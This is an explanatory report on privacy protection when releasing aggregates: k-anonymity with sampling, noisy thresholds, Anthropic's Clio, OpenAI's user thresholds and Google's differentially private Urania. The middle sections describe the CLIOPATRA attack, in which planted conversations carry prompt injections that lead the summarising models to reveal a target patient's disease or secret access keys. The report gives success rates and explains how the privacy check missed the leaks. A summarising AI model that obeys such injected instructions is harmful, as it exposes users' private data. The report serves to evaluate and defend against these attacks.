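Guidance on ε has begun to appear. In March 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues. NIST says the guidelines should help organisations judge claims such as a vendor's promise that its software makes re-identification impossible. In 2026 researchers at Harvard launched a public registry of real deployments of differential privacy, which should make it easier to compare organisations' practices.

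### Sampling before k-anonymisation

The two approaches can also work together. Li, Qardaji and Su (2011), in *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy*, prove that the following procedure is differentially private:

1. Include each record in a sample with a fixed probability, such as 20%.
2. Generalise every column by a scheme chosen before seeing the data.
3. Delete all rows whose combination of values occurs fewer than k times, and publish the rest.

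The sampling in step 1 makes the number of identical rows random. Without it, that number would reveal whether the last person was in the data. Suppose 28 patients, including Nora, fit one generalised description. The probability that exactly j of them are in the sample is 28 × 0.8/(28 − j) times what it would be without Nora. For a typical result, such as j = 6, this ratio is 1.02, so the published number reveals almost nothing about her.

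The ratio exceeds e, the limit for ε = 1, only if the sample contains at least 20 of the 28, which has a chance of about six in a billion. A sample is more likely to include an unusually large share of a smaller group, but with k = 20, step 3 deletes the rows of smaller groups. Groups of 28 are the worst case, so the release satisfies ε = 1 with δ of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. For ε = 0.5, δ rises to 8 × 10⁻⁶.

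Mondrian does not qualify for step 2 because its ranges use actual values from the data as endpoints, which can reveal, for example, the net worth of the richest person in a group. The holder may adapt the scheme to the data only with a differentially private method, which uses some of the privacy budget.

The procedure also discards most of the records, and step 3 would delete nearly everything in a table with many detailed columns. The procedure is safe only if the holder draws a fresh sample for each release, because even a differentially private answer computed from an already used sample can remove the uncertainty that protects people.

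### Averages and noisy thresholds

Microaggregation, which replaces values with group averages, can reduce the noise that differential privacy requires for releasing individual records. Suppose a hospital sorts its patients by age, from 0 to 100, and averages the ages in consecutive groups of 20. Replacing one patient may move others into neighbouring groups, but the changes to all the averages add up to at most 100/20 = 5 years. With ε = 1, noise of scale 5 is therefore enough, compared with 100 for individual ages. The reduction is smaller with several columns, because replacing one patient can change many groups.

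Groups based on the sensitive attribute can also protect privacy. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez describe a strict form of t-closeness in which the share of each sensitive value in a group is within a factor of e^ε of its share in the whole table. If the overall shares are already public, this limits what an attacker learns about a person's sensitive value much as differential privacy would. *When Differential Privacy Implies Syntactic Privacy* (2022) reports that using one mechanism to satisfy both models keeps the data more useful than using a separate mechanism for each.

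The holder can also use noise to decide which groups to publish. This matters for search queries and other text, where the list of groups comes from the data and publishing a phrase that only one person typed would reveal that the person was in the data. The holder adds Laplace noise to the size of each group and publishes the group only if the noisy size reaches a threshold. With ε = 1 and a threshold of 50, a group of 50 appears half the time, a group of 49 appears 18% of the time and a group of 45 appears 0.3% of the time. One extra member multiplies the chance of publication by at most 2.72.

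A group with a single member is the exception, because without that person it would not exist and could never appear. The chance that noise lifts it over the threshold must therefore count towards δ. If each person belongs to only one group, keeping this chance below one in a million takes a threshold of about 14 for ε = 1 and about 67 for ε = 0.2. If each person can belong to ten groups, the holder must divide the privacy budget among those groups, which requires more noise and a higher threshold. Urania, a system for summarising conversations with AI assistants, uses a threshold of this kind.

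## Minimum cluster sizes in the analysis of AI assistant conversations

Companies that run AI assistants want to know what people use them for, to improve their products and to find misuse. But the conversations contain medical questions and business plans that few users would want a stranger to read. Anthropic therefore has language models read the conversations and shows its researchers only descriptions of large clusters.

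### How Clio works

Anthropic introduced a system called Clio for this purpose in 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. A second model converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and the k-means algorithm sorts them into clusters.
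3. Clio discards every cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A stronger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model rates the privacy of each description, and Clio deletes the ones that contain private information.

In a run on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants, Clio put one user's request for a caption for a video about small-business marketing in a cluster called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so Anthropic can afford to analyse millions.

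The minimum cluster size applies in step 3. Clio counts accounts as well as conversations because one person can have hundreds of conversations, just as one patient can have several rows in a file of hospital visits. Unlike an r-gather algorithm, k-means does not enforce a minimum size, so the original version of Clio removed small clusters instead of adding conversations to them. Anthropic now also merges some clusters that are too small. Either way, rare uses disappear from the results, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse.

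To investigate abuse, Anthropic runs a different version of the conversation analysis that skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can trace its results back to individual accounts.

### Privacy tests

Tamkin and colleagues consider formal guarantees such as k-anonymity hard to apply to free text, so they rely on several imperfect safeguards and on tests. They had a model rate the privacy of 5,000 Claude conversations at three stages, on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 means the text could identify an individual, 2 a specific organisation or small community, and 3 a few thousand people. They counted text rated 1 or 2 as private information.

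| Text | Share with private information |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | about 10% |
| Summaries of single conversations | about 1.5% |
| Descriptions of clusters | none |

Almost all the cluster descriptions received a 5, and the rest received a 4. Tamkin and colleagues also tested the rating model on 1,237 descriptions, after adding invented private details such as names and addresses to about half of them. The model classified 98% of the descriptions correctly.

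These results suggest that Clio rarely repeats names or addresses from ordinary conversations. They are weaker evidence about attribute disclosure, because the scale measures how many people a text could refer to, not how sensitive it is. A description that mentions the illness of an unnamed man of 47 could get a good rating, although a colleague might recognise him. The tests also did not include anyone trying to make the system fail.

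### Descriptions that quote

A large cluster does not protect its members if its description quotes one of them. To measure this risk, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics for *CanaryBench* and planted invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases in about 60% of them. He then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it.

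Of the 52 clusters that contained planted text, 50 (96%) had a description that revealed some of it. Each description quoted only a few conversations, so just 51 of the 1,835 planted items appeared. When Mehta required at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleted text that looked like contact details or planted phrases, nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

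Mehta did not test the two safeguards separately, but his figures suggest that the minimum size did little. The 32 remaining clusters still contained 1,699 of the planted items, or 93%, and each contained some. Deleting the text must have prevented most of the leaks, and it worked perfectly in part because Mehta knew what the planted items looked like. Clio's descriptions are not supposed to quote anyone, so the 96% is not an estimate of its leak rate.

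### OpenAI's threshold of 100 users

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI sorts ChatGPT conversations into fixed categories instead of writing free descriptions of them. A model first removes personal details from the conversations. Five classifiers then label them, each using a list of up to 333 labels, and OpenAI publishes only results aggregated over 100 users.

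Fixed labels cannot repeat a name or an unusual phrase that somebody typed, so this method has fewer ways to leak private text. However, it can count only the uses that OpenAI thought to list, whereas Clio can discover others. The threshold is still necessary because five lists of 333 labels each allow about four trillion combinations, and a rare combination could single out a conversation.

### When the attacker supplies the members

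Minimum sizes protect people only if the attacker does not know about the other members of the group. An attacker who controls 49 members of a group of 50 can rule them out, leaving one person.

Planting fake records in a hospital's files would be hard, but anyone can open accounts with an AI assistant and write conversations. Suppose the minimum is 50 and an attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the target's. Clio discards the cluster unless someone else's conversation joins it. If the target's does, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description of it. The attacker then knows that somebody else wrote a similar conversation, and anything unfamiliar in the description must come from that person.

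Raising the minimum to 500 does not prevent this attack, although the attacker would have to plant 499 conversations instead of 49. Requiring many different accounts makes the attack more laborious, but one person can hold many accounts. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, each published insight must represent "a meaningful diversity of users and inputs", which one person with 50 accounts would not provide. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic has used Clio to find and ban networks of automated accounts, so attackers evidently can create many accounts but risk losing them.

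OpenAI's threshold has the same weakness in principle. An attacker with 99 accounts could plant conversations in a rare category so that one more user would make it large enough to publish, then subtract the planted conversations from the published total. Annamalai and colleagues outline attacks of this kind on the systems of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google but have not carried them out.

### The CLIOPATRA attack

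The researchers tested the idea on their own copy of Clio. To avoid attacking real people, they invented 100 patients, each with an age, a sex, some symptoms and one of 47 diseases. A model then wrote a realistic request for medical advice about each patient. The researchers mixed each request with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and 49 planted ones. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

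The planted conversations resembled the patient's and also contained instructions to the models that summarise conversations and clusters, a technique called prompt injection. In the most cautious version of the attack, the attacker named a disease only if a published cluster matched the patient. Annamalai and colleagues ran the copy with four families of models:

| Models running Clio | Patients for whom the attacker named a disease | Correct answers | Correct guesses for the same patients without Clio |
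|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% | 20% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 16% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 24% |

Qwen gave the weakest protection. Claude gave the strongest, perhaps because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude models. Even with Claude, the attacker learned the diseases of 17 patients and made no mistakes.

The attack works only if the first summary mentions the patient's disease. With Claude models, 49% of the summaries of patients' conversations did. This is far more than the 1.5% in Anthropic's own test, but every conversation here was medical, and a disease not linked to a named person would not count as private on Anthropic's scale.

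In another test, the attacker extracted secret access keys from 56 of 100 conversations about programming. These conversations included a request for the assistant to reproduce the key unchanged, which probably made the key more likely to appear in the summary.

The attack succeeded much less often as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it revealed the disease of 26% of patients when there were 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues kept the average cluster at 50 conversations, so the number of clusters rose from 20 to 2,000, and the planted conversations were less likely to end up in the patient's cluster. The 2% represents only two patients, and although both answers were correct, two cases are too few to show how reliable the attack is at that scale.

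### Why the privacy check missed the leaks

Annamalai and colleagues left out Clio's final privacy check in these runs and tested it separately. Across the four model families, they collected 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had learned a patient's disease. The check flagged none of them, even when a stronger Claude model performed it, and it gave more than half of them the highest possible rating.

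According to the model's explanations of its ratings, the descriptions contained no names or places, and age, sex and symptoms were common information. But common attributes can together form a quasi-identifier, as in Sweeney's Massachusetts attack. The result is compatible with the 98% accuracy that Tamkin and colleagues measured, because their test emphasised details such as names, addresses and finances, which are easier to recognise as private.

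Human reviewers might do better, since a cluster description about one patient looks odd. But Annamalai and colleagues also tested a disguised version of the attack, in which at most 15% of the descriptions mentioned the patient's age, sex or symptoms, and its answers were still all correct.

### Anthropic's 2026 pilot and audit

The risk matters more now that people outside Anthropic can see the clusters. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pilot in which research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers saw only cluster descriptions and counts, not the conversations, and Anthropic has since made those descriptions and counts public.

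Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it. The company also gave the clusters to a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London, whose team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team identified nobody and found no violation of the company's threat model, which sets out the harms and attackers it wants to guard against. (The threat model adopts the three criteria in the EDPB's draft guidelines.)

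The team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because cluster descriptions can repeat distinctive wording from a tool that many people use. Anthropic does not count this as a violation, since nobody could connect the project to an identifiable user or organisation. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, so that only extremely widely used tools could appear, and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

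Anthropic acknowledges that readers can sometimes recover a count it has withheld. In its example, 70% of a cluster's 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, although Anthropic has suppressed that category for being too small. The same subtraction can recover a missing cell in a hospital table. Anthropic considers recovering a count harmful only if it helps to reveal something about an identifiable person or a small group. That is reasonable for frustration levels, but a single conversation in a category such as "has considered suicide" would deserve more caution.

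### Could someone plant conversations in a real study?

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. The company publishes sampling dates only after a study, so attackers would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would then have to be selected in the random sample, end up in the same cluster and pass both automated and human review.

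Random sampling is probably the greatest obstacle to the attack. If a study uses one conversation in a hundred, an attacker can plant 5,000 to get about 50 into the sample, but the target's own conversation still has only a 1% chance of being included. All of CLIOPATRA's tests included the target's conversation. When it is missing, a stranger with similar symptoms may complete the cluster and mislead the attacker. For example, an attack might name the right disease for 17% of targets who are in the sample and a stranger's disease for 0.1% of those who are not. If only 1% of targets were in the sample, 63% of the attack's answers would be right, compared with nearly all if every target were in it.

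Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study's design in advance and plant conversations to suit it. Malicious users reportedly already send Claude large numbers of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues think an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than today's most practical one.

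They are right about the audit. The Imperial team examined finished clusters, so its failure to identify anyone is little evidence of what planted conversations could have achieved. Anthropic's argument is also slightly inconsistent, because the company says it treats no part of a study's configuration as secret but relies partly on attackers not knowing the question and dates in advance. But nobody has shown that the attack works on a random sample of 250,000 conversations with human review. The evidence so far suggests that the risk is low for most users, though it doesn't guarantee any user's privacy.

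### Urania

The guarantee of differential privacy would hold even if an attacker had written all the conversations except the target's. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, present a system from Google that applies this idea to a process like Clio's:

1. Summarise the conversations and convert the summaries into numbers, as Clio does.
2. Find cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means, and assign each conversation to the nearest centre.
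3. Add noise to the size of each cluster, and skip those whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, have a model choose up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Add noise to the keyword counts and keep the most common keywords.
5. Have a model write a description from these keywords alone.

Prompt injection has little effect here. A planted conversation can make the model in step 4 choose the wrong keywords, but only for that conversation. The model that writes the description receives no conversations or summaries, so an injected instruction cannot make it reveal one.

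### What the guarantee costs

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public dataset of conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in its results. The values of ε below are the sums of the amounts they used for clustering, keywords, cluster sizes and the keyword list:

| Total ε | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| no noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
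| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to 300 at ε = 5, mainly because the private clustering algorithm found fewer usable centres. Even the strictest setting, ε = 5, gives only a weak worst-case guarantee.

The descriptions also become vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because its keyword list did not include "Russian". Still, a language model comparing the two systems' descriptions preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would mind the loss of detail more.

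They also tested for leaks by hiding one sensitive conversation among 99 others in half of 200 runs, then trying to tell from the descriptions which runs contained it. The test scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania with ε = 21, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The difference is small because the test used only the output. CLIOPATRA suggests that the greater danger comes from attackers who also control some of the input.

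Annamalai and colleagues therefore tried CLIOPATRA against Urania, using the list of possible diseases as the keyword list, which favours the attacker. (Kairouz helped develop both Urania and the attack.) The table shows how often the attacker was right after naming a disease:

| Models | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
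| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

In theory, ε = 25 guarantees almost no privacy, since it lets one conversation change the odds by a factor of up to 72 billion. The attack still became much less reliable, because the noise sometimes put the wrong disease in the description. At ε = 50, the noise was too weak to protect patients when Urania used Qwen models.

### Urania on Gemini conversations

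Google has since used Urania with a far stricter guarantee. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's assistant, Gemini. The total ε was at most 0.04, so an attacker's estimate could rise from 50% to at most 51%. They also removed every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations.

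Random sampling partly explains why ε could be so small. For example, if each conversation has a 1% chance of being included in an analysis, ε = 1.6 for the sample becomes about 0.04 for the full set of conversations. Large datasets also help, because the same amount of noise has less effect on a large cluster. The analysis produced about 800 clusters, some quite specific, such as "Generating images of people in Brazil jerseys". This suggests that the loss of detail in Liu and colleagues' experiments is less serious for a company with millions of conversations. However, Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not read the conversations to check whether the models had classified them correctly, so they treat the results as approximate.

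The guarantee covers a single conversation, not all of a person's conversations. For someone with 100 conversations, ε = 0.04 becomes ε = 4, which allows an estimate to rise from 1% to 36%. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a method that protects all of a user's records together. It scores how closely each record matches each topic on a predetermined list, limits each user's total contribution and adds noise to the sums. A language model then describes the noisy figures, and a program rejects any claim the figures do not support. Because of the limit, heavy users do not need more noise than others, but a predetermined list cannot reveal unanticipated uses, which Anthropic designed Clio to find.
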